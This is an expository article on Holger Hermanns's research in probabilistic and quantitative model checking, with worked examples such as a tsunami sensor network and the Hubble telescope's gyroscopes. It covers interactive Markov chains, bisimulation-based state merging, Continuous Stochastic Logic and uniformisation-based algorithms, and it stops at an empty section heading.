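# Holger Hermanns's work on probabilistic and quantitative model checking

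## The questions Hermanns asks and the models he uses

Holger Hermanns is a computer scientist at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany. He works on probabilistic model checking, in which a computer takes a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random and calculates how likely the system is to fail, respond late or reach its goal. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) write in *Probabilistic Model Checking* that the field's techniques and range of applications have grown considerably over the past twenty-five years. Hermanns has worked on such methods since the 1990s, nearly always with co-authors.

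*The How and Why of Interactive Markov Chains* (Hermanns and Katoen, 2010) starts with an offshore network of wireless sensors that must detect a tsunami and pass on the warning in time, even when messages get lost and sensors break. Systems like this have numerical requirements, such as less than one hour of downtime a year or at least 99.96% of packets arriving on time.

A proof of correctness in the usual sense settles neither requirement. *Performance Evaluation and Model Checking Join Forces* (2010), by Hermanns, Christel Baier, Boudewijn Haverkort and Joost-Pieter Katoen, explains why, using the example of TCP, the protocol that delivers data packets reliably and in order over the internet. A typical correctness model of TCP can show that "all packets will eventually arrive correctly", but it gives no information about delay. A typical performance model gives an average delay, but it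 ignores the sequence numbers that keep packets in order, so it cannot show that they arrive correctly. An engineer cannot combine the two results, because they come from different and possibly unrelated models. Hermanns and his colleagues want a single model that supports both kinds of analysis.

The tsunami network shows another problem with a yes-or-no check. If the model allows any message to get lost, it also allows a run in which every message gets lost. "Every warning arrives within five minutes" is then false for both good and bad networks, which differ in how probable the failing runs are. In the lecture series *From Concurrency Models to Numbers*, Hermanns therefore set the goal of guaranteeing that a system does its task within limits on time and energy, or better, that it does so with a probability above a threshold. The abstract of a talk with the same title at Université Grenoble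 Alpes gives concrete examples, including whether it is a good idea to ride a bicycle with a wireless brake.

### Measuring a system or calculating from a model

One way to get such numbers is to build the system, or a prototype, and time it. Hermanns and Katoen grant that measurement is routine in engineering and gives precise, concrete insight into a real system. But they object that the experiments are not reproducible, are hard to scale up and are difficult to generalise beyond the particular set-up. Researchers sometimes run the real code on virtual hardware instead, which makes large experiments cheaper and easier to repeat. Hermanns and Katoen object that it remains unclear how much the added control distorts the timings.

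A modeller can calculate a number for a system that does not exist yet, describing the system in just enough detail to get that number with the required accuracy. In his lecture slides *The Quest for Quantifiable Quality*, Hermanns says this suits systems that nobody has built yet, that sit inside a physical environment, or that are "not so easy to play with". Most of these are safety-critical, expensive or numerous. Models are especially useful when failures are rare, because a team that wants to confirm by observation that downtime stays below an hour a year has to watch the system for years, and would much rather know before building it.

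The calculation requires a model, and Hermanns and Katoen concede that building one takes extra, nontrivial work. The results of the calculation describe the model, so they hold for the system only as far as the model matches it.

Models do not guarantee reproducibility either. In *Revisiting a Pioneering Concurrent Stochastic Problem*, Garavel, Hermanns and Parker tried to redo the calculations for a 1994 model of a four-processor mainframe computer with current software. The published description had one wrong action name and did not specify two of the three streams of events that load the machine. A second paper on the same model assigned the repair rate differently. On one reading of the text, the rate at which the workload passes from one phase of the day to the next came out near 0.00000004, but the original model had used 0.00334. The researchers needed the original model's source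 files, which they still had, to resolve such points.

### States, delays and races

The simplest model Hermanns builds on is the labelled transition system, which consists of states and steps between them, each step labelled with an action. A sensor might go from "idle" to "sending" by the action *detect* and back to "idle" by *transmit*. If the model of the receiver also has a *transmit* step, the two can take that step together, as a handshake, so a modeller can assemble a large system from small ones. In his slides, Hermanns counts this among the strengths of labelled transition systems, but he dislikes that they do not represent time, cost or probability.

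These models represent the passage of time with random delays, which usually follow the exponential distribution. This distribution has a single parameter, the rate λ. A delay ends within d time units with probability 1 − e^(−λd) and lasts 1/λ on average. For example, a delay with rate 2 per hour lasts half an hour on average and ends within the first half-hour with probability 1 − e^(−1), about 0.63.

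Exponential delays are memoryless, which means that however long a delay has lasted, the remaining time has the same distribution as at the start. The probability that a delay outlasts t + d, given that it has outlasted t, is e^(−λ(t+d)) / e^(−λt) = e^(−λd), which does not depend on t. Somebody who has waited an hour for the delay with rate 2 still has half an hour to wait on average. This property makes calculation much easier, because a state need not record how long the system has been in it, and when one of two parallel delays ends, the other continues at the same rate.

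Real equipment is often not memoryless. A battery that has run for three years is closer to failure than a new one. Modellers account for this by replacing the single delay with several exponential ones, so that the battery passes through phases (new, worn, nearly empty) before it fails. These combinations, called phase-type distributions, can approximate any distribution of delays as closely as the modeller likes, though each phase adds a state to the model.

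A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) is a model that moves between states after exponentially distributed delays and has no nondeterministic choices. Its transitions are labelled with rates, whereas those of a labelled transition system are labelled with action names. In *Passed the test of time*, a Saarland Informatics Campus press release on a 2023 award, Hermanns gives the example of asking such a model how probable it is that the fuel in a nuclear power plant is still below its critical temperature at 5 p.m.

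When several delays run in the same state, the first to end determines where the system goes. Hermanns and Katoen work through an example in which two delays, with rates 0.6 and 0.3, lead from the starting state to different states. The time until the first of them ends is also exponentially distributed, and its rate is the sum of the two rates, 0.9, so the system leaves the starting state after about 1.1 time units on average. The delay with rate 0.3 ends first with probability 0.3/0.9, or 1/3.

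The probability that it wins within 3 time units is smaller, because the race may not be over by then. Which delay wins is independent of how long the race takes, so the two probabilities multiply:

(1/3) · (1 − e^(−0.9 · 3)) = (1/3) · (1 − e^(−2.7)) ≈ 0.31

The delay with rate 0.6 ends first within the same period with probability 0.62, and neither delay has ended by then with probability 0.07. Without the other delay, the one with rate 0.3 would have ended within 3 time units with probability 0.59, so the race roughly halves that probability. To find the probability that a whole system fails before a deadline, an algorithm has to combine races like this one over every path that leads to a failure.

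### Choices that chance does not settle

Some behaviour in a system is unspecified rather than random. Baier and colleagues describe a news website where a dispatcher sends each request to the server with the shortest queue. This rule does not cover two equally short queues. Performance evaluation traditionally filled such gaps with probabilities, for instance one half for each server, and some tools did so without any notice to the user. The result then depended on a hidden assumption that might not match the real dispatcher's behaviour.

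Nondeterminism means that a model leaves a choice open and gives it no probability. A Markov decision process (MDP) allows this. In each state someone chooses an action, and the next state is then determined at random. A policy is a rule that settles every open choice. Much of the literature, including Hermanns's slides, calls this a "scheduler". A policy may depend on the current state alone or on the whole history so far, and it may choose at random.

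An event has a single probability once a policy fixes the model's open choices, but a range of possible probabilities until then. Suppose server A drops a request with probability 1% and server B with probability 3%, and the model leaves the choice between them open. The probability of losing a request then lies between 1% and 3%, whatever the dispatcher does. Baier and colleagues describe calculating such bounds as the way to analyse a model with open choices, since the true probability stays within them however an engineer later makes those choices. They wrote in 2010 that the algorithms for models combining open choices with continuous time were much less developed than those for models that move in discrete steps.

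Designers can choose whether to assign a probability to a failure. Hermanns, Katoen and colleagues consider it often appropriate, early in a design, to model the loss of a message or the failure of a processor simply as something that may happen, because its likelihood is unknown or deliberately left unspecified. Later, when the internals of the system matter more, designers add probabilities to refine the model.

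### Model checking and its main obstacle

Model checking automatically checks whether a model meets a formally stated requirement. In the basic version, the program searches the model's states and returns either "yes" or a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the requirement. Baier and colleagues consider counterexamples, more than proofs, the method's main strength because they help engineers find flaws in the model and in the real system. Some of that benefit disappears when the requirement is about a probability. If the requirement allows an accident with probability at most 0.001, a single run that ends in an accident does not show that the model violates it. However, the same program can use one model both to check for ordinary logical errors and to calculate performance figures.

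The main obstacle is the state-space explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states as components are added. Ten sensors with four states each have 4^10 joint states, about a million, and twenty have about a trillion. In 2010 Baier and colleagues wrote that the best ordinary model checkers could handle about a billion states on off-the-shelf machines, and far more for certain special problems. They considered the explosion even more severe for probabilistic models, where the program also has to do numerical work such as solving systems of linear equations. Size was already a problem in the mainframe model of 1994. Its published description has four processors running in parallel, but Garavel and colleagues found that the files the software actually analysed had one equivalent process instead. The substitution shrinks the model, but a modeller who makes it by hand may introduce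 errors.

### From Erlangen to Saarbrücken

That mainframe model came from the group where Hermanns started out. He was a research associate at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg from 1993 to 1998, according to Academia Europaea's member page *Holger Hermanns*. The group's head, Ulrich Herzog, was an expert on queueing theory, the mathematics of customers waiting for a limited number of servers. Queueing models date back to the telephone exchanges of the early 1900s and are poorly suited to parallel computers, where a job may split into parts or need several resources at once. Herzog's group turned to process algebra, a formal language for describing systems as small interacting processes, and added random delays to it.

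Hermanns finished his doctoral thesis at Erlangen in 1998 and moved to the Formal Methods and Tools group at the University of Twente, where he wrote the monograph *Interactive Markov Chains* (2002). He has held the chair for Dependable Systems and Software at Saarland University since 2003, at first while also working part-time at Twente.

On 1 May 2025 Hermanns also became scientific director of Schloss Dagstuhl, a centre in Saarland that hosts research meetings for small groups of computer scientists. He initiated the Center for Perspicuous Computing, a joint project of Saarland University and TU Dresden that studies how software and AI systems can make their behaviour and decisions understandable to people. The project began in 2019. He was its spokesperson until 2024 and has been vice spokesperson, under TU Dresden's Raimund Dachselt, since January 2025. In November 2026 the German Research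 Foundation approved the project's third and last funding period, from 2027 to 2030 (TU Dresden, *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme*, 2026).

In the press release on the 2023 award, Hermanns describes two problems in using models. The first is how to get an adequate model at all, and the second is "What and, above all, how can I 'interrogate' my model properly". Interactive Markov chains, which keep named actions and exponential delays as two separate kinds of step, address the first problem by letting a modeller build a large model out of small ones. For the second, Hermanns and his co-authors developed algorithms that check a CTMC against requirements in Continuous Stochastic Logic (CSL), a formal language for statements about probability and timing. The title of Hermanns and Katoen's tutorial, *Performance analysis := (process algebra + model checking) x Markov chains*,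 combines the two. In deep statistical model checking (DSMC), a trained neural network serves as the policy of an MDP, and the analyst simulates many runs to estimate how often the system reaches its goal.

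## Building large probabilistic models from small parts

When a sensor and a receiver take the step *transmit* together, a performance model must specify how long the joint step takes. The designers of the first stochastic process algebras (process algebras with random delays) disagreed about this. The best-known ones date from the 1990s: TIPP from Herzog's group in Erlangen, PEPA by Jane Hillston in Edinburgh, and EMPA by Marco Bernardo and colleagues. All three attach a rate to each action, so (*transmit*, 2) means a delay with rate 2 followed by *transmit*.

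### The rate of a joint action

Suppose the sensor performs *transmit* at rate λ and the receiver performs it at rate μ. Hermanns, Herzog and Katoen (2002), in *Process algebra for performance evaluation*, compare rules for combining the two rates. TIPP multiplies them. PEPA takes the longer of the two mean delays, adjusted for how much of the action each component can perform. EMPA forbids the combination. One component sets the rate, and the others must be passive, meaning they accept any rate.

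If both rates are 1, each component takes one time unit on average to get ready. The product rule and the longer-mean rule both give a joint rate of 1, as does EMPA once the modeller makes one side passive. The joint step then takes one time unit on average, which is too short if it has to wait until both components are ready. While both delays are running, their rates add to 2, so the first ends after half a time unit on average. Because the other delay is memoryless, it takes another full time unit on average, making the total 1.5.

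Choosing a better rate does not help, because the longer of two exponential delays is not exponential. If both delays have rate 1, they have both ended by time t with probability (1 − e^(−t))², which is about 0.009 for t = 0.1. An exponential delay with the same average, 1.5, would have ended by then with probability 0.064, about seven times as high.

The rules for passive components also differ, and a reader has to know them to interpret the numbers in a model. In one example from the survey, a component has three passive versions of an action *a*, and only one of them leads to an action *b*. Its partner performs *a* with rate μ. In TIPP and PEPA, *b* follows with probability 1/3, but *a* happens three times as fast in TIPP as in PEPA. EMPA counts the other two versions as one because they are identical, so *b* follows with probability 1/2.

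### Two kinds of step

Hermanns and Michael Rettelbach proposed separating the action from the delay, and Hermanns developed the idea into interactive Markov chains (IMCs). An IMC has a set of states, one of them initial, a set of actions, and two sets of transitions. An interactive transition has an action name and takes no time, while a Markovian transition has only a rate. An IMC with no Markovian transitions is a labelled transition system, and one with no interactive transitions is a CTMC.

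In an IMC, the sensor and the receiver each go through a delay with rate 1 before they are ready for *transmit*. The combined model starts with both delays running, moves to a state in which only one component is ready, and reaches *transmit* when both are. The wait is the longer of the two delays, which averages 1.5 time units. The modeller doesn't have to choose a formula for the joint rate, because *transmit* has no rate.

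Parallel composition puts two IMCs side by side and names the set of actions that they share. Hermanns and Katoen define it by these rules:

- A shared action happens only when both components can take it, and both then move.
- Either component can take any other action alone.
- Either component can complete a delay alone, and the other component stays where it is.

The last rule relies on memorylessness, which lets the receiver's delay continue at its old rate when the sensor's delay ends.

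Once the model includes every component that synchronises on an action, the modeller can hide that action. Hiding renames it to τ, the internal action, on which no further component can synchronise. Internal actions happen before any delay can end, a rule called maximal progress. The rule holds because nothing outside the model can postpone an internal action, and an exponential delay has probability zero of ending the instant it starts.

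The order of these operations matters. Suppose a sensor is ready to *transmit*, and in the same state its battery may die after a random delay. While *transmit* is visible, the sensor may have to wait for a receiver, and the battery may die first. If the modeller hides *transmit* before adding the receiver, the sensor always transmits at once and the battery never dies in that state, so the calculated failure probability is too low.

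Composition can also add timing to an untimed model. Suppose *detect* is followed by *transmit* in the model, and processing the measurement in between takes a random time. Without changing the model, an engineer can write a separate delay process that takes *detect*, passes through a small CTMC and then takes *transmit*. When the two are composed with both actions shared, the original model cannot transmit until the delay process is ready. If the engineer later measures the processing time more accurately, they only have to replace the delay process. Hermanns and Katoen (2000) used this method in *Automated compositional Markov chain generation for a plain-old telephone system* to add delays to a specification of a telephone system.

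### Merging states before they multiply

Composition makes large models easy to write, but their components' state spaces still multiply. Bisimulation counters this by treating states as equivalent if they can match each other's behaviour step by step. A grouping of states into classes is a strong bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class meet two conditions. First, for every action and every class C, s can take the action into C exactly when t can. Second, unless an internal action is possible, s and t have the same total rate into each class C. For example, a state with two delays of rate 1 leading to equivalent states matches a state with a single delay of rate 2.

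Weak bisimulation also ignores internal steps, so a chain of them collapses into one or disappears. It cannot merge successive exponential delays in this way, because the sum of two exponential delays is not exponentially distributed.

Merging bisimilar states can even remove open choices. Hermanns and colleagues describe a queue with two identical servers. When both are idle, the model leaves open which one takes the next job. The two outcomes are bisimilar, so merging them removes the choice.

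Performance analysts already knew this idea for Markov chains as lumpability, the condition under which they can merge states without changing the results. Hillston and Peter Buchholz proved that lumpability coincides with the strong bisimulation of stochastic process algebra, which gave analysts an efficient algorithm for finding the states to merge. But the algorithm needs the whole state space as input, and a large system's state space may be too big to store.

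Modellers get round this by shrinking the parts before combining them. Parallel composition and hiding preserve both equivalences, so replacing a component with a smaller bisimilar one doesn't change the behaviour of the whole. The maximum probability of reaching a goal within a time limit also stays the same, as long as goal states are not merged with other states.

Ten identical, independent machines that each cycle through four states (working, failed, under repair and being tested) have 4^10 = 1,048,576 joint states. If only the number of machines in each state matters, the modeller can merge all joint states with the same counts. Ten machines can be spread over four states in 13 · 12 · 11 / 6 = 286 ways, so at most 286 states remain. In a merged state with six working machines, failures occur at six times the rate for one machine.

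The modeller never needs the million states. Two machines have 16 joint states, which merge into 10. Adding a third machine gives 10 · 4 = 40, which merge into 20, and so on:

| Machines | All joint states | States built at this step | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 64 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 140 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 880 | 286 |

This example is the best case for merging states. If the ten machines all had different failure rates, or if the requirement concerned machine 7 in particular, most of them could not merge.

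*Compositional performance modelling with the TIPPtool* (Hermanns, Herzog and colleagues, 2000) reports a small case with less symmetry. One stream of jobs feeds two queues, each with three places and its own server, which gives 128 states. A single queue with its server has 8 states and shrinks to 5. Combining two of these reduced models gives 25 states, which shrink to 15. Adding the arrivals gives 30 states, the most at any step, and these shrink to 22.

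Industrial models are harder. In *Compositional Dependability Evaluation for STATEMATE* (2009), Böde, Herbstritt, Hermanns and colleagues extended a commercial tool in which engineers design systems as state diagrams, and applied their method to train control. In the largest version that Hermanns and Katoen quote, the construction produced 1,350,908 states, and a final round of merging cut them to 416,274. Parts had already been reduced during construction, so these figures understate the total reduction. The construction took nearly three days, compared with 19 minutes for a version with a tenth as many states, so the time grew much faster than the number of states.

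### Fault trees and architecture languages

Most engineers draw diagrams rather than write IMCs by hand, and software can translate the diagrams into IMCs. Hermanns and Katoen argue that any performance figure calculated from a diagram depends on the exact meaning given to the notation, and that a diagram's meaning should be built from the meanings of its parts.

Fault trees, one such notation, come from the early nuclear industry and show which combinations of component failures lead to a catastrophe. Dynamic fault trees add spare parts and the order of failures. An early attempt to define them formally as CTMCs revealed ambiguities, including trees that leave a choice open, for instance when one event disables two units that share a single spare. Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga instead translated each element of a tree into its own small IMC and composed the results. A gate with one main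 unit and one spare becomes six small IMCs. The open choices stay in the model, where an analyst can see them.

The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), which the Society of Automotive Engineers standardised, describes the hardware and software of embedded systems. In the European Space Agency's COMPASS project, parallel composition joins a model of a system's normal behaviour with a model of its faults. *A Tutorial on Interactive Markov Chains*, by Arnold, Gebler and colleagues, also lists applications to chip design, satellites and water treatment.

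### Deadlines when choices remain open

To analyse a finished model, the modeller hides all actions, because no further component can delay them. Maximal progress then removes every delay that competes with an internal action, and weak bisimulation collapses the internal steps. If no open choice is left, the result is a CTMC, which standard algorithms can analyse. Until 2010, analysts could analyse only IMCs that reduced to a CTMC in this way. Lijun Zhang and Martin Neuhäußer then published a method for the others.

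The method calculates the maximum probability, over all policies, of reaching a set of goal states within a time limit. If the goal states are failures, this is the worst-case probability of failure. A policy's choices can be based on only the current state and the total time elapsed, because using the rest of the history or choosing at random cannot raise the maximum.

The best action can depend on how much time is left, as an example in Hermanns and Katoen's survey shows. Action α leads to the goal with probability 1/2, after a delay with rate 1. Action β always leads there, but only after thirty consecutive delays with rate 10 each, which take 3 time units in total on average. With 2 time units left, α succeeds with probability 0.43 and β with probability 0.02. With 4 left, the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.96. The best policy therefore chooses β when more than about 3 time units remain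 and α when fewer remain.

To find the maximum, the algorithm divides the time limit b into k steps of length δ. A state whose delays have total rate E is left within one step with probability 1 − e^(−Eδ); otherwise, the model remains there. The algorithm then works backwards from the deadline. With no steps left, the probability is 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere. For each additional step, it averages over the random moves and takes the largest value wherever there is a choice.

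This allows at most one delay to end per step, whereas in the continuous model several can. If λ is the largest total rate in any state, the probability of two or more in one step is at most (λδ)²/2. For a time window that starts at 0, the true maximum p and the calculated value p_δ satisfy

p_δ ≤ p ≤ p_δ + k · (λδ)²/2 + λδ

So the calculated value is never too high, and the analyst can choose δ in advance to keep the error as small as required. For example, if λ = 10 and b = 3, there are k = 3/δ steps and the error is at most 150δ + 10δ = 160δ. To keep the error to at most 0.01, δ can be at most 0.0000625. The calculation then takes about 48,000 steps, for a period in which at most 30 delays end on average.

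The number of steps grows roughly with (λb)² divided by the permitted error, so doubling the time limit quadruples the number of steps. The problem is worst for models that mix fast and slow events. If messages take a millisecond on average and the time limit is an hour, λb is 3.6 million, and the same error of 0.01 requires about 650 trillion steps. Hermanns, Krčál and Křetínský (2013), in *Compositional Verification and Optimization of Interactive Markov Chains*, cite a later algorithm that reduces the amount of computation from the order of (λb)²/ε to the order of √((λb)³/ε), where ε is the error. For the example with 48,000 steps, these expressions give 90,000 and about 1,600, though both leave out constant factors.

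The same paper points out that modellers could build IMCs from parts, but the published methods of analysis mostly required the complete, closed system. It gives an algorithm for calculating what a single component can guarantee in an unknown environment. In one example, the environment may or may not join in an action at the start. If it does, the component reaches its goal within 1.5 time units with probability 0.95. If it does not, the component can choose a faster route, which raises the probability to 0.99. The guarantee is the lower of the two, 0.95. In another example, the environment can refuse ever to reply, so the guarantee is 0 unless the analyst assumes something about how soon replies come. The algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

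### Delays that are not exponential

All of this assumes exponential delays, but many real delays are not exponential. Hermanns and colleagues partly defend the assumption in their survey, arguing that if an engineer knows only the average of a delay, the exponential distribution is the best guess in the sense that it adds the least further information. But engineers often know more than the average. For example, they may know that a technician inspects a pump every thirty days, and such regular intervals are not memoryless.

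Non-exponential delays are usually approximated by phase-type distributions, which IMCs accommodate easily because a delay process can contain any CTMC. But a close approximation can require very many phases. The thirty delays of action β approximate a fixed delay of 3 time units, but their total has a standard deviation of 0.55, or 18% of the mean. For n equal phases, the standard deviation is 1/√n of the mean, so reducing it to 1% takes 10,000 phases.

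When delays run at the same time, their state counts multiply. *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (Nielsen, Nielson and colleagues, 2012) gives the construction for waiting until two phase-type delays have both ended. With m and n phases, it needs mn + m + n states, which is 960 for two delays of thirty phases each. Running the same two delays one after the other needs only 60.

In *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026) write that many real delays are hard to approximate with phases. Their examples are the time until a component fails, which a Weibull distribution usually fits better, and the nearly fixed time between inspections. They use stochastic automata, which replace exponential delays with timers. Each timer starts at a random value, which can follow any continuous distribution, and counts down to zero.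 Like IMCs, these models keep the passage of time separate from actions.

Their method divides the possible values of each timer into intervals. It chooses the interval probabilistically and leaves the exact value within it as a nondeterministic choice. The true probabilities lie between the minimum and maximum probabilities of the resulting finite MDP. For a file server with room for three waiting requests and uniformly distributed times between arrivals, they calculated the probability of handling five requests without an overflow. The bounds were 0.331 and 0.348, and ten million simulated runs gave 0.340. The calculation took 2.3 seconds and used about 229,000 states.

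The bounds were further apart in other cases. With eight arrivals, exponentially distributed times between them and room for five requests, the bounds were 0.108 and 0.459, while simulation gave 0.284. For a queue with a hundred places and Weibull-distributed times between arrivals, one calculation with over two million states gave bounds of 0.000 and 0.924, which are too far apart to be of much use. Narrower intervals usually help, but D'Argenio and colleagues have not proved that the bounds converge to the true value, and they give an example in which narrower intervals make the upper bound worse. The method also does not yet handle time limits, so it cannot replace IMCs for questions about deadlines.

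## Checking probability and time requirements automatically

Before the late 1990s, performance analysts mostly calculated two kinds of probability from a CTMC. Steady-state probabilities describe long-run behavior, such as the fraction of time a network is available. Transient probabilities describe a single moment, such as the chance that a server is down one hour after it starts. Hermanns told Saarland Informatics Campus that performance evaluation therefore had "a rather limited 'catalogue of questions'".

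Many requirements concern what happens while a system runs. In *A tool for model-checking Markov chains*, Hermanns, Katoen and colleagues (2002) use the Hubble space telescope as an example. Its steering unit has six gyroscopes, and any three are enough to keep the telescope fully accurate. With fewer than three, the telescope goes into sleep mode until a space shuttle brings repairs, and with none it crashes. The model assumes that each gyroscope lasts 10 years on average, that entering sleep mode takes about 3.5 days and that a repair mission takes two months to prepare. One requirement is that a fully working telescope has at most a 10% chance of entering sleep mode within 2.7 years.

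In the model, the transient probability that the telescope is asleep at exactly 2.7 years is about 0.5%, but the probability that it has gone to sleep at some point by then is about 3.1%. The figures differ because a repair usually ends the sleep after a couple of months. An analyst who wanted the second figure had to describe the relevant runs informally or alter the Markov chain by hand.

### Continuous Stochastic Logic

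Aziz, Sanwal, Singhal and Brayton introduced Continuous Stochastic Logic (CSL) in 1996 to state such requirements precisely. They proved that an algorithm can in principle always determine whether a CTMC meets a CSL requirement. But the proof uses the theory of algebraic and transcendental numbers, and in *Efficient CSL Model Checking Using Stratification* (2012), Zhang, Jansen and colleagues call the resulting algorithm impractical.

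Baier, Katoen and Hermanns added an operator for long-run probabilities in 1999 and gave algorithms that approximate the probabilities numerically. In 2000 they and Haverkort found a much faster method, and the four published the full theory in 2003 as *Model-checking algorithms for continuous-time Markov chains*.

A modeller first attaches labels to states, such as "asleep" or "crashed". CSL combines these labels with "and" and "not" (written ¬), and has two operators that compare a probability with a bound:

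- **P, for the probability of a run.** P≤0.00001(¬one U crashed) requires that the telescope crashes without ever passing through the state labelled "one", where one gyroscope works and the telescope is still awake, with probability at most 0.00001. The U stands for "until": the system reaches a state of the second kind, and every state before that is of the first kind.
- **P with a time limit.** P≤0.1(¬crashed U≤2.7 asleep) requires that the telescope goes to sleep within 2.7 years, without crashing first, with probability at most 10%.
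- **S, for the steady state.** S≥0.98(available) requires that a network is available at least 98% of the time in the long run. The Hubble model is no use as an example here, because in it the telescope eventually crashes with probability 1.

Formulas can also contain other formulas. For example, S≥0.9(P≤0.01(up U≤24 down)) requires that, in the long run, the system spends at least 90% of its time in states from which it has at most a 1% chance of failing within 24 hours.

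### Freezing states and counting ticks

The model checker works through a formula from the inside out. It finds all the states that satisfy the innermost part, labels them, and then treats that label like any other. The steady-state operator and the until operator without a time limit lead to systems of linear equations. The time-limited until is the most expensive operator, and the method from 2000 handles it in these steps:

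1. Freeze the goal states and the forbidden states by deleting every transition out of them.
2. Calculate the probability of each state of the changed chain at the time limit t.
3. Add up the probabilities of the goal states and compare the sum with the bound.

In the changed chain, a telescope that goes to sleep never wakes up, so the probability that it is asleep at 2.7 years equals the probability that the original telescope has gone to sleep by then. Freezing the forbidden states prevents a run that breaks the rule from later counting as a success. Analysts can then use the transient analysis they already had.

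Step 2 uses uniformisation, which Jensen described in 1953. States of a CTMC have different total rates, so the chain leaves some sooner than others. Uniformisation replaces these rates with a single random clock that ticks at rate q, which must be at least as high as the largest total rate in any state. At each tick the chain either moves or stays where it is, and it stays more often in slow states. The probabilities at time t are then

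π(t) = π(0) · Σ U^k · e^(−qt) · (qt)^k / k!, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here π(0) and π(t) list the probability of each state at the start and at time t. The matrix U contains the probabilities of moving between states in one tick, and U^k contains those for k ticks. The remaining factor, e^(−qt) · (qt)^k / k!, is the probability that the clock ticks exactly k times by time t, so the formula averages over the possible numbers of ticks.

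The telescope is a small example if we treat it as asleep as soon as the fourth gyroscope fails. The failure rate is 0.6 per year with six working gyroscopes, then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so q can be 0.6. The first tick always causes a failure. After that, a tick causes the second failure with probability 5/6, the third with probability 2/3 and the fourth with probability 1/2. The clock ticks an average of 1.62 times in 2.7 years.

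| Ticks in 2.7 years | Probability of that many ticks | Probability of being asleep after them | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.9184 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0568 | 0.278 | 0.0158 |
| 5 | 0.0184 | 0.556 | 0.0102 |
| 6 | 0.0050 | 0.748 | 0.0037 |
| 7 | 0.0011 | 0.864 | 0.0010 |
| 8 or more | 0.0003 | above 0.92 | 0.0003 |

The products add up to a probability of 0.031, so the requirement holds. A direct calculation gives the same result. Each gyroscope fails within 2.7 years with probability 1 − e^(−0.27), or about 0.237, so the probability that at least four of six independent gyroscopes fail in that time is 0.031.

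The sum has infinitely many terms, but the terms left out add at most the probability that more ticks occur than the sum covers. Stopping after seven ticks, for instance, causes an error of at most 0.0003. The model checker can therefore calculate in advance how many terms it needs for the required accuracy.

The work grows in proportion to qt. For a largest rate of 10 and a time limit of 3, fifty terms are more than enough to keep the error below 0.01, whereas the first method for IMCs with open choices needed about 48,000 steps. Fast events still require a lot of computation. If the Hubble model includes the 3.5 days the telescope takes to go to sleep, one state has a total rate of 100.2 per year. The clock then ticks about 270 times on average, but the answer is almost the same.

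### Why merging states is safe

The 2003 paper also proves that merging bisimilar states does not change whether any CSL formula is true, provided that the merged states have the same labels. The Hubble model already merges states this way because it records only how many gyroscopes work, which leaves seven possible counts instead of 64 combinations of working and failed gyroscopes.

Bisimilar states have the same total rate into each class of states, so the probability of moving from one class to another does not depend on which state in the first class the system is in. States in a class also share their labels, so step 1 freezes either the whole class or none of it. The merged chain therefore reaches the goal by time t with the same probability as the original. The same argument applies to nested formulas, since states that agree on the inner formula receive the same new label.

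An engineer can therefore shrink a model once and check any number of requirements on it. Hermanns and colleagues estimated in 2002 that their tool could handle a few million states directly, and up to hundreds of millions if the modeller merged states first. Merging states for a single requirement can shrink the model further. For example, once the goal states are frozen, the modeller can merge them all into one, because nothing that happens afterwards affects the answer.

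### How far to trust the Hubble result

Hermanns and colleagues point out that the real telescope did go to sleep within 2.7 years. This does not prove the model wrong, since an event with a probability of 3.1% sometimes happens. But they describe the model's timing assumptions as "not necessarily realistic", and its result depends heavily on them.

If each gyroscope lasts 10 years on average, the fourth failure comes after an average of 9.5 years. If the average lifetime were 5 years, the telescope would have a 20% probability of entering sleep mode within 2.7 years, and the requirement would fail. The actual outcome is more than six times as likely with a 5-year average lifetime as with a 10-year one. The requirement holds only if the average lifetime is above about 6.7 years, and an engineer cannot determine whether it is by making the calculation more accurate.

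The model also treats gyroscope failures as independent. If all six came from the same faulty batch, several early failures would be more likely than the model implies, even if the average lifetime were correct.

Researchers have since developed methods for models with uncertain numbers. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe parametric model checking, which can quantify how unknown parameters affect the result, and uncertain Markov models, which represent the uncertainty from estimating a model from data. For the telescope, an analyst could then report the range of lifetimes for which the requirement holds, but someone would still have to find out whether the real lifetime is in that range.

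### The first tool and its run times

Hermanns and colleagues implemented the algorithms in the Erlangen–Twente Markov Chain Checker, or E⊢MC². To their knowledge it was the first model checker for CTMCs, and it took about twelve person-months to write. They tested it on a 300 MHz workstation with 256 MB of memory and compared uniformisation with the 1999 method, which solves a system of integral equations by dividing the time limit into intervals.

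Their first case study has two queues in a row, and the second blocks the first when it is full. With room for 20 jobs in each queue, the model has 861 states. Calculating the probability that the whole system fills up within 2 time units took 0.45 seconds with uniformisation. The older method took 448 seconds with 64 intervals and nearly eight hours with 512. Extending the time limit from 2 to 1,000 raised the calculation time for uniformisation to only 0.64 seconds, because the program detects when the probabilities have stopped changing.

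In the second case study, one server visits a number of stations in a fixed order and serves any job that is waiting. Hermanns and colleagues checked how likely a busy station is to get a visit within 1.5 time units:

| Stations | States | Uniformisation | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 240 | 0.2 s | 31 s |
| 7 | 1,344 | 0.8 s | 309 s |
| 10 | 15,360 | 12 s | 7,090 s |
| 13 | 163,840 | 172 s | not reported |

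Requirements with a time limit did not always take the longest to check. For 13 stations, computing the probability, with no time limit, that the server serves station 1 before station 2 took 651 seconds, while computing the long-run probabilities took about 200 seconds.

Uniformisation was also more accurate. In one test, the program calculated the probability that a hundred consecutive delays, each with rate 1, end within 100 time units. The exact value is 0.513298. Uniformisation matched all six decimals in 0.02 seconds, while the older method with 64 intervals took 38 seconds and gave 0.764.

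When a probability is very close to its bound, small errors can still make the tool give the wrong yes-or-no answer. If the formula is nested inside another, the mistake affects the outer formula too. The tool avoids this for requirements that something happens with probability 1, or with a probability above 0, by searching the graph of states instead of calculating. For other bounds, Hermanns and colleagues planned to add a third answer, "don't know".

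### Requirements with several stages

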